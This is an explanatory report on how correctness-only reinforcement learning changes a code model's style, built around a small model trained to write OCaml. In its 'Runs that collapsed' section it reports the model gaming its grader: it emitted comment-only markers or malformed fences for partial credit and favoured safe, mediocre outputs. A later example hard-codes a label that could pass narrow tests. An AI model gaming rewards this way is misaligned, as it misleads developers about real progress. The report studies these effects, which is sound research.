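# How reinforcement learning that rewards only correct code changes a model's coding style

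## What does it mean to reward only correct code, and what is coding style?

Language models that write code usually learn in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) in a huge quantity of text and public source code. In post-training, developers adjust the model to do useful things on request. In reinforcement learning, a common post-training method for code, the model attempts programming problems, a computer runs the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The training is correctness-only when the reward depends only on whether a program is valid and passes its tests, not on how it is written.

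Rewarding only correctness leaves much of a program's style open, since two programs can give the same answers and look nothing alike. Training with this reward can still change a model's coding habits. In this report, style drift means that a model makes certain stylistic choices more or less often over training, although the reward does not measure them. *Training a small model to write better OCaml with RLVR and GRPO* (2026), by the software company nilenso, describes the clearest reported case, a small model that the company trained to write OCaml, a programming language.

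### From samples to a push

The starting model is the model just before reinforcement learning, whether or not developers have already tuned it to follow instructions. In a training step, the model receives a problem and writes several programs to solve it, called samples. The samples differ because the model picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so one sample may open with a loop and another with a call to a ready-made function.

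nilenso's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning with GRPO* grades each sample with a short script that saves it to a file, runs the problem's tests on it with an eight-second limit, and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's account of how it post-trained a model of 106 billion parameters, describes a similar grader. The software extracts the last block of code from each response and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no harm. The program faces up to 50 tests and earns 1 only if it passes all of them. Amazon drew 64 samples for each problem.

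To turn rewards into changes in the model, many developers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for mathematics. GRPO scores each sample against the other samples for the same problem. The resulting number is the sample's advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

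Suppose the model writes eight programs and three pass. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, so each pass lies 0.625 above the mean and each failure 0.375 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

√[(3 × 0.625² + 5 × 0.375²) ÷ 8] ≈ 0.484

Dividing by it gives each pass an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. (This is the form of the standard deviation in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give +1.21 and −0.72.)

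The algorithm then raises the probability of tokens in samples with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in samples with a negative one. A cap limits how much changing any one token's probability can improve the objective in a single update. In the basic version in *DeepSeekMath*, every token in a sample gets the same advantage, so the calculation doesn't separate the choices that made a program pass from incidental choices of style. If two of the three passing programs use recursion and the third uses a loop, every token in all three gets +1.29, whether it opened the loop, made the recursive call or got the arithmetic right.

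The size of the advantage also depends on how rare success is. If only one of eight samples passes, its advantage is +2.65. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the model. Chang and colleagues therefore drew four samples for each problem before training and discarded the problems on which all four passed.

### Partial credit

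Groups in which every attempt fails are a serious obstacle for a weak model, so developers often reward progress short of a pass. The OCaml experiment gave some credit for type-checking (checking, before the program runs, that it doesn't do things like add a number to text) and for compiling (translating the program into a form the machine can run). *Training a Golang Expert SLM(Small Language Model) with NemoRL(GRPO) & Ray* describes a similar approach for the language Go, with a partial reward for syntactically valid code and a full reward for functionally correct code.

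Rewards of this kind still count as correctness-only here because they depend only on validity and behaviour. But partial credit can influence training more than its size suggests. If eight samples all fail the tests but three of them compile, and compiling earns 0.2, the mean reward is 0.075 and the standard deviation is about 0.097. The three that compile then get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, the same as in the earlier group. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, so the push towards code that merely compiles is as strong in this group as the push towards correct code was in the earlier one.

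### The pull back to the starting model

Many versions of this training add a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of the starting model, called the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* estimates this penalty for each token as *r* − log *r* − 1, where *r* is the probability the reference model gave the token divided by the probability the model in training gives it. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. A coefficient, set to 0.04 in that work, determines how much the penalty counts against the reward.

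Developers now often leave the penalty out. A widely used Hugging Face training library sets the coefficient to zero by default, and its documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, cites several studies that found the term inessential. Chang and colleagues kept it at zero for most of their coding stage, then raised it to a nominal 0.000001 to guard against instability. Whether the penalty also preserves coding style is a separate question, which depends on how training affects the model's choice among equally correct programs.

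### How much of current training works this way

Test results remain one of the main sources of reward for code models. Amazon's pipeline gives a reward only when all the tests pass, both in the competitive-programming stage and in the later coding-agent stage, where the model works through a software task in many steps. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team argues that test-based rewards suit most coding tasks, not just the contest puzzles that earlier work concentrated on. The team had models write both the solutions and the unit tests, and kept the tests on which independently generated solutions agreed most. Many of its tasks require library calls, and the team spread the tasks over several languages to encourage language-specific idioms.

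A second Qwen Team report, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), says that a test suite's pass/fail result is widely regarded as the most reliable reward for tasks such as fixing a bug in a real project. It adds that unit tests cover only "a thin layer of intent".

But few large models are trained with this reward alone. The Qwen3-Coder-Next training also penalised unfinished runs and malformed tool calls, and *The Verification Horizon* studies rubrics and user feedback alongside tests. Amazon's last training stage rewards responses that a judging model prefers. It is therefore hard to tell which reward, if any, produced a commercial model's distinctive coding style. Small experiments with a single kind of reward give clearer evidence of how a reward affects style, although their models are far weaker.

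### One task, three styles

Coding style here means the choices that can differ between two programs that do the same thing. These include naming, comments, error handling and the program's overall approach to the task. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for grading by tests because the space of programs equivalent to any reference solution is too large and complex for text comparison to account for.

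Summing the even numbers in a list is enough to show the range. In OCaml, `let` gives something a name, a function's inputs follow its name without brackets, and `n mod 2 = 0` is true when `n` is even. The first version uses a loop and mutation, meaning that it changes a stored value as it goes:

```ocaml
let sum_even numbers =
  let items = Array.of_list numbers in
  let total = ref 0 in
  for i = 0 to Array.length items - 1 do
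    if items.(i) mod 2 = 0 then total := !total + items.(i)
  done;
  !total
```

`ref 0` makes a box that holds 0, `:=` puts a new value into the box, and `!total` reads the value in it. The first line of the body copies the list into an array so that the loop can access each element by position. The loop then adds each even number to the value in the box.

The second version leaves the work to library functions, the ready-made functions supplied with the language:

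```ocaml
let sum_even numbers =
  List.fold_left ( + ) 0 (List.filter (fun n -> n mod 2 = 0) numbers)
```

`List.filter` keeps the elements that satisfy a test, here the unnamed function that begins with `fun`. `List.fold_left ( + ) 0` starts from 0 and adds the remaining elements one by one.

The third version uses explicit recursion and pattern matching:

```ocaml
let rec sum_even numbers =
  match numbers with
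  | [] -> 0
  | n :: rest ->
    if n mod 2 = 0 then n + sum_even rest
    else sum_even rest
```

The word `rec` lets the function call itself, and `match` chooses what to do based on the shape of the list. For an empty list, `[]`, the function returns 0. For a list with first element `n` followed by `rest`, written `n :: rest`, it returns the sum for `rest`, plus `n` if `n` is even. The recursion is explicit because the programmer wrote out a traversal that the library could have supplied.

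Given the list 1, 2, 3, 4, each version returns 6, and a test-based grader would give all three the same reward. However, the third version doesn't do any additions until it reaches the end of the list, and OCaml's official tutorial *Lists* warns that a function of this shape may run out of memory for pending calls when the list is long. A variant that carries a running total avoids the problem. A demanding enough test could therefore reveal a difference between these styles, but most tests of such a function would not.

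OCaml programmers have preferences among the three versions. *Mutability and Imperative Control Flow*, another official OCaml tutorial, advises a mostly functional style by default, which means avoiding changes to stored values where possible. It also approves of a summing function that keeps a loop and a mutable total safely hidden inside. The second and third versions are both functional by that standard, so a model becomes more functional if it moves from the first to the third, but moving from the second to the third only means it has stopped using the library.

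Researchers can measure such differences at scale. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025), a paper on identifying a program's author from its style, lists features such as the mix of loop types, use of recursion, comment density and nesting depth. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024) compared code from five language models with human solutions and sorted the style inconsistencies into 24 types. The models differed clearly from the human programmers but rather little from one another. According to the literature review in *Show and Tell* (2025), several studies found that model-written solutions can pass their tests and still differ markedly from human code in structure, verbosity and documentation, even when the language and algorithm are the same. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning.

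### Two meanings of drift

"Drift" can refer to two changes, either of which can happen without the other. The first is a shift in the average style. If 30% of a model's programs used explicit recursion before training and 70% do afterwards, the average has shifted a lot, but the model's programs may be as varied as before. This would be the case if, on each problem, recursive samples went from three in ten to seven in ten.

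The other change is concentration, the narrowing of a model's samples onto fewer distinct ways of writing a solution. For example, a model might use recursion in half its samples on every problem before training. After training, it might use recursion in every sample on half of the problems and library functions in every sample on the rest. The overall share of recursion would still be 50%, so a count across all the programs would show no drift, but the samples for any one problem would no longer vary in this way. The headline figure from the OCaml experiment, a fall in imperative solutions (those built on loops and mutation) from 7% to 2%, is a shift in the average.

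Evidence that bears on concentration often comes as pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* samples for a problem passes the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing *n* samples, counting the *c* that pass, and working out the chance that a random choice of *k* of them would contain no pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The estimate is averaged over all the problems. For the group of eight with three passes, pass@1 is 0.375, pass@2 is about 0.64 (1 − 10/28), and pass@8 is 1.

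Reinforcement learning often raises pass@1 more than pass@k for larger *k*. In the *Rufus-Air* coding stage, pass@1 on a benchmark of programming problems rose from 68.6% to 75.9%, and pass@8 from 85.1% to 87.4%. Pass@8 had less room to rise, which explains part of the difference, but training also removed a larger share of the pass@1 failures (about 23%) than of the pass@8 failures (about 15%). *DeepSeekMath* reports a starker difference in mathematics, where training improved the accuracy of a majority vote among the samples but did not improve pass@k. Its explanation is that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without adding much fundamental ability.

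We would expect that pattern if samples were narrowing onto a few reliable solutions, but it is weak evidence about style, because eight identical correct programs get the same score as eight quite different ones. To measure concentration directly, a researcher needs several samples for each problem and a rule for deciding when two programs are written the same way.

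## What happened when a small model was trained to write correct OCaml?

Kiran Gangadharan of nilenso wanted a model that would run on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and help with exploring OCaml. Gangadharan started with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-following model with 1.5 billion parameters. It had learned from public GitHub code in 92 programming languages, and OCaml is one of the rarer ones. The model knew some OCaml syntax and could solve trivial problems, but only about two in ten of its programs compiled.

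### Ten thousand problems and a graded reward

nilenso could not find a good set of OCaml problems. It used the language model Claude to translate part of AceCode-87K, a collection of programming problems with tests, and ran some automatic checks on the result. This gave about 10,000 training problems. In the published training loop, the model receives the text of a problem and the grader receives its tests. There are no example solutions to imitate, so the model didn't pick up its new style by copying OCaml answers during this stage.

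Training every parameter would barely have fitted on the one graphics card that nilenso rented, so nilenso used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model fixed and trains small sets of added parameters. There were about 37 million of these, roughly 2.5% of the model's size. According to the page for the released model, nilenso's *Qwen2.5-OCamler-1.5B-Instruct*, the model wrote eight samples of up to 700 tokens for each problem. The coefficient for the KL penalty was 0.01, a quarter of the value in *DeepSeekMath*. In nilenso's experience, too strong a penalty slowed learning, and too weak a penalty made it easier for the model to collapse into producing junk.

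Type-checking made up 25% of the reward, with partial credit that depended on the number of errors. Compilation made up 10%, also with some partial credit. The remaining 65% went only to programs that passed every test, so a program that compiled but failed a test could still receive 35% of the reward.

A plain pass/fail reward, like the one in the company's earlier tutorial, had given this model too little to learn from. Some rough arithmetic shows why. If 2% of samples pass, about 85% of groups of eight contain no pass at all, and a pass/fail reward has no effect on those groups. But if 20% of samples compile, about 83% of groups contain at least one that does. (Both figures treat the samples as independent and all problems as equally hard, and the 2% is only an illustration.)

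The graded reward also changes what the model learns from a group as passes become more common. The table gives the advantages for three groups of eight, assuming for simplicity that a program that fails type-checking scores 0.

| Group of eight | Fails type-checking | Compiles, fails tests | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fail type-checking, 3 compile, none pass | −0.77 | +1.29 | none |
| 4 fail type-checking, 3 compile, 1 passes | −0.79 | +0.29 | +2.29 |
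| 3 fail type-checking, 3 compile, 2 pass | −0.98 | −0.08 | +1.59 |

When no sample in a group passes, training pushes the model strongly towards code that merely compiles, but once two samples pass, it pushes slightly against such code. For a weak model, most groups will have no passing samples, so much of the training teaches it to write valid OCaml.

### Runs that collapsed

Several runs went wrong. In one, the output collapsed into repeated `(* BEGIN *)` and `(* END *)` markers, which OCaml ignores as comments. nilenso doesn't explain why the markers earned a reward, but a file that contains only comments has nothing that could fail a type check, so it plausibly received the credit for valid code. Another run produced endless Markdown code fences, the marks that set code apart from ordinary text. nilenso traced this to a bug that gave malformed fenced output a consistent partial score.

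In another run, the model fell back on English sentences and junk text. Its earlier tuning as a chat assistant seems to have contributed. When it was unsure about the OCaml, it often apologised or began to explain how it would solve the problem. These answers scored 0, but so did serious attempts that failed, so at first the reward did little to discourage the chatter. nilenso responded by reading the samples, adding penalties for degenerate output and limiting the size of each update to the model.

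These collapses differ from style drift, although both are unintended results of the same kind of training. The collapsed runs earned reward through faults in the grader, or failed to earn any, and their output was no longer a real attempt at the problem, whereas style drift occurs among real attempts. Fixing the code-fence bug removes the reason to write code fences, but a grader with no bugs would still give a loop and a recursive function the same score.

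nilenso found that the model often earned steady, mediocre rewards instead of attempting a full solution that might fail. If safe programs that compile but do the wrong thing tend to look alike, partial credit could affect the model's style even when the grader has no faults.

The reward was not strictly based on correctness alone, because the penalties depend on the form of an answer as well as on whether it works. nilenso aimed the penalties at junk, not at loops or library calls, and describes correctness as the only training objective. That seems fair, but a penalty that happened to catch long or repetitive programs could have had some effect on style.

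### More valid code, and somewhat more correct code

nilenso compared the starting model and the trained model on 1,000 problems adapted from several sources, including the programming-puzzle site LeetCode and a set of Lisp exercises. Some came from AceCode, which also supplied the training problems, so parts of the evaluation may resemble what the model had practised on.

The clearest gain was in how often the code compiled, which rose from about two in ten attempts before training to about seven in ten after. Correctness improved less. The trained model solved more of the easy and medium problems and improved slightly on the hard ones, which nilenso sums up as "somewhat more correct code". Many attempts that would once have failed on syntax or types now compiled but failed the tests.

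So a good deal of the trained model's code is valid but doesn't solve its problem. This includes much of the code that shows the new style, so we shouldn't conclude that the training filtered out bad OCaml and left the style of good OCaml behind.

### Less mutation, and fewer library calls

The share of imperative solutions fell from 7% to 2%, which is a large relative drop, but the model rarely wrote such solutions even before training.

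nilenso's reading of the code adds detail. The trained model used fewer `for` loops and fewer stored values that change as the program runs. It used pattern matching more often, where the starting model had nested one `if` inside another. It also made less use of `failwith`, which raises an error and stops the program unless other code catches it.

When the trained model used recursion, it often wrote a tail-recursive helper, a small inner function whose call to itself is the last thing it does. Like the running-total variant of `sum_even`, such a helper leaves no unfinished calls in memory. The starting model more often wrote less efficient recursion that left calls pending and took quadratic time, so doubling the length of a list roughly quadruples the running time.

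One of nilenso's examples is harder to judge. The starting model caught failures inside a function that it applied to each item, and then raised them again with `failwith`, so one bad item stopped everything. The trained model's version skipped the bad item and carried on. On clean input, the two designs can give identical results. On bad input they behave differently, and which one is right depends on what the program is for. (Silently dropping a payment record, for example, could be much worse than stopping.)

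The trained model also used the standard library less, which nilenso counts as a regression. The starting model often used short calls such as `List.map`, `List.filter` and the fold functions, and it used `List.nth` and `List.hd` to get an element by position or from the front. For the same kinds of problem, the trained model tended to go through the list with a recursive helper and pattern matching. nilenso says the model overused this approach and sometimes failed a problem that the starting model had solved in three lines.

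Writing out the traversal by hand each time is legitimate OCaml, but it makes the code longer. *The OCaml system*, the language's official manual (Leroy, Doligez and colleagues, 2026), defines a copy of `List.map` with recursion and pattern matching to show that there is no magic in it, and explains that the library supplies the function because programmers often need it. The released model's page advertises "correct, idiomatic OCaml code", but nilenso's own account of the experiment reports that the model got worse at using idiomatic library functions.

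The drop in imperative code from 7% to 2% doesn't measure the model's shift from library calls to recursive helpers, since both are functional. That shift is arguably more surprising, because OCaml programmers generally encourage functional code but have no similar reason to avoid `List.map`. The evidence for the shift is weaker, though, because it consists of nilenso's description and examples.

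### The exchange-rate program, line by line

nilenso illustrates the shift with two versions of a function called `get_exchange_rate`. Both begin with the same line:

```ocaml
let get_exchange_rate (arg1 : string list) : (string * 'a) list =
```

The function takes a list of strings and returns a list of pairs. Each pair holds a string and a second value, whose type the line leaves open with `'a`. Both versions use the awkward name `arg1`, which suggests the problem supplied this line.

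The starting model's version then creates a box that holds an empty list and goes through the input:

```ocaml
let rates = ref [] in
List.iter (fun cmd ->
```

`List.iter` is a library function that runs some code on each element of a list. So even the imperative version relies on the library for its traversal, and the mutation lies in what it does with each element. Next, it tries to split the string at its commas:

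```ocaml
let parts = String.split_on_comma cmd in
```

The function `split_on_comma` appears not to exist. OCaml's *Stdlib.String(3)*, the reference page for string functions, lists `split_on_char`, which takes the separating character as an input, but not `split_on_comma`. OCaml's *Module Stdlib.String*, which documents an extended version of the same module, doesn't list it either. The name is a reasonable guess, but the compiler would reject the program at this line unless something outside the program defined the function.

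The code goes on to take the first three parts with `List.nth` and name them `source`, `target` and `rate`. If `rate` is not empty, it adds a pair to the front of the stored list:

```ocaml
rates := (source ^ "-" ^ target, float rate) :: !rates
```

The `^` operator joins strings, so the first half of the pair would be something like "USD-GBP". The second half contains another error, because `rate` is a string and `float` converts an integer to a floating-point number (one with a decimal part), according to OCaml's *Stdlib(3)*. The program should use `float_of_string` instead. Its last line, `!rates`, returns the stored list.

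Replacing the two faulty calls would give a valid program that takes a sensible approach, reading two currencies and a rate from each string and returning them. The results would be in reverse order because the program adds each new pair to the front, which may or may not affect whether it passes the tests.

The trained model's version defines a recursive helper that uses pattern matching on the list:

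```ocaml
match commands with
| [] -> []
| command :: rest ->
```

An empty list gives an empty result. Otherwise the helper splits the first string with `String.split_on_char ','`, which does exist. It then checks whether any part begins with a certain label:

```ocaml
if List.exists (fun part -> String.starts_with "rate=" part) parts then
```

The library defines `starts_with` with a named input, so programmers usually write `String.starts_with ~prefix:"rate=" part`. Leroy and colleagues explain that OCaml accepts a call without the names if it supplies every input, but discourages this and issues a warning. A call without `~prefix:` is therefore valid unless the compiler's settings turn warnings into errors.

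If there is such a part, the code filters the list for it, which repeats the search it has just done, and takes the first match with `List.hd`. It uses `String.sub` to cut off the five characters of `rate=` and keep the rest. Then it builds the result:

```ocaml
("USD-EUR", rate) :: get_exchange_rate_helper rest
```

The program hard-codes the currency pair instead of reading it from the input, so it labels every rate it finds "USD-EUR". It also leaves the rate as a string, which the open type `'a` allows. The helper skips any string that has no part beginning with `rate=`.

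If the input contained the string `USD,GBP,0.79`, the starting model's program, with its two calls repaired, would return "USD-GBP" with the number 0.79, while the trained model's program would return nothing. If the string were `from=USD,to=GBP,rate=0.79`, the trained model's program would return 0.79 under the wrong label, and the repaired program would stop with an error when trying to read `rate=0.79` as a number. nilenso doesn't print the task or its tests, so it isn't clear which program, if either, assumes the right input format. The trained model's fixed label could even pass if every test used dollars and euros.

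The trained version is clearly better in one way, since it should compile and the original should not. It is also closer to the functional style that OCaml's tutorials recommend. But its logic isn't obviously better, and the fixed label is worse than anything in the original's plan.

The two versions also fit nilenso's general description only partly. The trained version's helper is not tail-recursive, because it still has to attach a pair to the list after the inner call returns. The trained version also calls seven different functions from the `List` and `String` modules, while the original calls only two real ones and one invented one. It does write the traversal by hand, though a single call to `List.filter_map` could have handled it.

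The main difference between the two programs is that one compiles and the other doesn't, so the reward would distinguish them whatever their style. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether training moved the model from one style of working code to another, which is the more interesting claim.

### What could lie behind the 7% and the 2%

The same problem may affect the percentages. nilenso doesn't state which programs it counted or what rule it used to classify a solution as imperative. The rule matters for programs like the original exchange-rate one, which changes a stored value without a `for` or `while` loop, so a search for `ref` would find it but a search for loops would not.

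The choice of which programs to count could matter even more. Suppose each model wrote one program for each of the 1,000 problems. If the percentages cover all the programs, the number of imperative ones fell from 70 to 20, which would be a real change in what the model writes. But if they cover only programs that compile, the number stayed at about 14, which is both 7% of the starting model's roughly 200 and 2% of the trained model's roughly 700. The share would then have fallen only because the trained model wrote about 500 more programs that compile in other styles.

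Those 500 programs don't necessarily reflect a change in preference. The starting model might already have been attempting them in a functional style but getting the syntax or types wrong, and training could have corrected those mistakes without changing the style.

Counting only programs that pass their tests could also skew the comparison, because the trained model solved problems that the starting model could not, and some problems suit recursion better than others. A fairer test would compare the styles of the two models' programs only on problems that both solved.

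Some of nilenso's observations come close to that test. Sometimes the starting model solved a problem in three lines, but the trained model got the same problem wrong because it added an unnecessary helper. A larger supply of valid code can't explain why the trained model abandoned a short, working solution. These cases seem to be the best evidence in the experiment that the model's habits changed, although nilenso doesn't say how many there were.

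The experiment also involved only one small model and one language, and nilenso reports no repeat of the successful run. If the count really did fall from 70 to 20 out of 1,000, luck in drawing the evaluation samples is very unlikely to explain the drop. But luck in the training itself may have played a part, and a second run with the same settings might have ended with a different habit, such as heavy use of folds. There was also no comparison with a model trained on the same problems in some other way, so it is hard to separate the effect of this reward from the effect of further training on OCaml in general.

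It is also unknown when the change happened during training. The released model's page lists three passes through the training problems, but nilenso found that the model learned very little after about one and a half, and warns that extra passes can reinforce shortcuts the model has already found. The recursive helpers may have been part of how the model learned to write valid code if they spread while the compile rate was rising. If they kept spreading after it levelled off, something else was probably driving them. Counting the helpers in copies of the model saved during training would help show which happened.

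## How can a reward that ignores style favour one style over another?

Training that rewards only correct code can still change a model's style if the model's code passes the tests more often in one style than in another. The training reinforces whole programs, so it spreads habits that are common among passing programs, whether or not those habits helped the programs pass.

### Credit for the whole program

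Basic GRPO gives every token in a sample the same advantage, so a passing program's comments get as much credit as its logic. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this follows whenever the reward comes only at the end of a sample.

Ordinary GRPO also spreads the blame for a failing program over all of its tokens. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) describes a method that runs a failing program alongside a reference solution, finds the first point where the two computations diverge, and penalises only the code there. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, pass@1 was 82.1% with this method and 79.0% with ordinary GRPO. Penalising random places instead moved the results back towards those of ordinary GRPO. The method still spreads the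 credit for a passing program over all of its tokens, so it would continue to reinforce incidental features of successful code.

Whole-program credit reinforces the incidental features of passing programs and discourages those of failing ones, so it favours a style whose programs pass more often. In the earlier group of eight, three programs pass with an advantage of +1.29 each and five fail with −0.77 each. If two of the passing programs and one of the failing programs use recursion, and the other five use loops, the advantages add up to about +1.81 for recursion and −1.81 for loops, so the update favours recursion. If the two styles passed equally often, the updates would favour neither on average, although chance can still move the model towards one of them.

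### The covariance rule

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general rule for effects of this kind. They wanted to explain why models trained on human preferences become more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, but the mathematics applies to any measurable feature of a response. For a given problem, let *g* be 1 if a program uses recursion and 0 if it doesn't, and let *r* be the program's reward. After a small amount of idealised training:

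change in the average of g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

Here β is the strength of the training, and a larger β means a weaker pull back to the starting model. Cov(g, r) is the covariance of the feature and the reward among the starting model's samples, which is the average of *g* × *r* minus the product of their averages. It is positive if recursive programs have a higher average reward than the others.

With a pass/fail reward, the covariance has a simple form:

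Cov(g, r) = p × (1 − p) × (a − b)

In this formula, *p* is the share of samples that use recursion, *a* is their pass rate and *b* is the pass rate of the other samples. If 30% of samples use recursion and pass 35% of the time, while the others pass 20% of the time, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.15, or 0.0315. The model drifts toward the style with the higher pass rate. For a given gap in pass rates, the drift is fastest when the model uses each style half the time, and there is none if the model never uses one of them.

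The rule compares programs written for the same problem and then averages over problems. This matters because a model may use different styles for different kinds of problem. Suppose it mostly uses recursion on hard problems about trees and library functions on easy problems about lists. Recursive programs would then fail more often overall. But if the two styles passed equally often on each problem, the covariance would be zero and training would favour neither. Pooling the pass rates across all problems would wrongly predict that training favours library functions.

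Partial credit can make training favour, at first, a style that never produces working code. In nilenso's scheme, a program that compiled but failed its tests could earn 0.35. If one style always compiles but never passes, and another passes 20% of the time and otherwise earns nothing, their average rewards are 0.35 and 0.20, so a small amount of training favours the first. In the exact version of the rule, each program gets a weight of e^(βr), so occasional high rewards count for more as β grows, and the second style is favoured once β exceeds about 1.5. A pure pass/fail reward can't produce this reversal, because the style with the higher pass rate gains at every value of β.

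Even if the tests were perfect, a coding style could spread because the model makes fewer mistakes when using it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that when tests supply the reward, a bias towards an unwanted feature is best understood as a fault in the grading, but that doesn't seem right for coding style.

### What the rule leaves out

A real model uses the same parameters for every program and every problem, whereas the idealised rule assumes that training can adjust the probability of each program on each problem separately. According to *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026), the change in one sample's probability depends on the advantages of all the samples in its group, weighted by how much their updates overlap. A correct program can therefore become less likely if it closely resembles many incorrect ones. Shared parameters can also carry a habit from one problem to another, so if recursion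 helps on most problems, the model may start using it where it does harm.

How fast a style's share changes also depends on how the parameters are updated. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a model that chooses among several fixed strategies. Ordinary gradient ascent, which moves the parameters in the direction that raises the reward fastest, doesn't exactly follow the idealised rule, but a variant called natural gradient ascent does. With only two styles, the paper's formula for ordinary gradient ascent implies a change proportional to the square of p × (1 − p). The share still moves in the same direction, but much more slowly when the style is rare. Imperative solutions made up 7% of the total for nilenso's starting model. For the same gap in pass rates, the share of a style at 7% changes about a quarter as fast as that of a style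 at 50% under the idealised rule, and only about a fifteenth as fast under ordinary gradient ascent.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a related covariance formula, which predicts how quickly a model's token choices become less random. In GRPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the predictions correlated only weakly with the measured changes. The paper suggests this is because the theory assumes a simple update method, while the runs used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Although the test measured randomness and not style, it is a reason to doubt that the covariance rule can reliably predict the size of style drift, though the rule still helps explain how drift can arise.

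### From 30% to 80% in four rounds

A small gap in pass rates between styles can have a large effect over repeated rounds of training. This is easiest to see in a simpler procedure than GRPO, in which a developer samples programs from a model, discards the failures, retrains the model to imitate the rest, and repeats.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 300 use recursion and 700 use library functions. If 35% of the recursive programs and 20% of the library programs pass, the developer keeps 105 recursive programs and 140 library programs. Recursion's share therefore rises from 30% of the samples to 43% of the programs kept. If the retrained model uses recursion 43% of the time, the next round starts from that share.

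| Rounds of retraining | Share of recursive solutions | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 43% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 57% | 28.5% |
| 3 | 70% | 30.5% |
| 4 | 80% | 32.0% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of recursive to library-based programs by 35/20, or 1.75. Recursion becomes the more common style even though it starts out less common and fails 65% of the time. The overall pass rate also rises by 7.5 percentage points, although the model hasn't improved at writing either kind of program.

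The example assumes that the habit carries over to new problems and that the pass rate within each style stays fixed. The Price equation, which Frank (2025) applies to learning algorithms in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, helps show what the first assumption does. The equation comes from evolutionary biology and splits the change in an average trait into two parts. One is the covariance between the trait and relative success, which here means the pass rate divided by the average pass rate. In the first round this covariance is 0.0315 ÷ 0.245, or about 0.129, which accounts for the whole rise from 30% to 43%. The other is any change in the trait as it passes from one round to the next. The example sets this to zero by assuming that the retrained model reproduces exactly the mix of styles it learned from.

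In practice, the pass rates probably wouldn't stay fixed, since imitating correct library code should make the model better at writing it. Suppose the pass rate of library-based programs rose to 35% after the second round. The reward would then no longer favour either style, so the recursive share would stop growing at 57% but wouldn't go back to 30%. The model could therefore keep favouring recursion more than it did at first, even after it had become better at using the library.

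This cause of style drift should matter most for models that often fail. If recursive programs passed 95% of the time and library-based ones 90%, four rounds would only raise the recursive share from 30% to about 35%. GRPO would narrow the difference in drift between weak and strong models, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is smaller when nearly every program passes.

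### Does the OCaml model avoid the library because it misremembers it?

nilenso's model was weak and knew little OCaml, so a gap in pass rates could plausibly explain its move away from library functions. One hypothesis is that a small model often gets the library's details wrong. To call `List.fold_left`, it has to remember the name and also that the starting value comes before the list. `List.fold_right` takes the list first. Mixing up the two orders will usually fail type-checking, and so will inventing a function, as the starting model did with `split_on_comma`. By contrast, going through a list by explicit recursion needs only a few core constructs, such as `let rec`, `match` and `::`, which the model has probably seen far more often than any one library function.

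The more library calls a program makes, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. If a model gets each call right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, a program with one call has a 90% chance of avoiding such errors, but a program with five calls has only a 59% chance. nilenso's partial credit could have strengthened the effect, because an error that failed type-checking lowered the program's reward even if the program would have failed its tests anyway.

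However, explicit recursion takes more code, which leaves more room for mistakes in syntax and logic. The hypothesis holds only if mistakes in using libraries reduce the model's reward more than these other mistakes do.

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a pass/fail reward to train Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to solve programming-contest problems in OCaml. They then collected five programs for each of 100 new problems from the model before and after training, and had another language model label the mistakes. The share of programs that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%, and the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%.

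Misuse of built-in functions was therefore very common in this small model's OCaml, as the hypothesis requires. But syntax errors were also very common, which suggests that the model was prone to errors in the core language too. It is also unclear whether the trained model learned to make correct library calls or made fewer of them. Only making fewer calls would match the drift that nilenso describes. The exchange-rate example suggests that the model learned to make correct calls, since it split its strings with a real library function after training.

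If the hypothesis is right, the effect should weaken as models learn the language better. Lang, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested three OpenAI models on 721 programming tasks in *Perish or Flourish?*. In OCaml, 43% of GPT-3.5's programs failed to compile, as did 21% of GPT-4o's and 14% of GPT-5's. But the code's style didn't change as it did for nilenso's model. Imperative patterns, such as mutable references, appeared in 57% of GPT-3.5's OCaml programs, 42% of GPT-4o's and 80% of GPT-5's.

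They suggest that GPT-5 relies on imperative shortcuts to get correct answers. This is speculative, because the three models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning and the study didn't examine their training. Still, the result shows that a model can get better at OCaml without becoming more functional. That is compatible with the covariance rule, which favours whichever style a particular model gets right more often.

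### How to test the hypothesis

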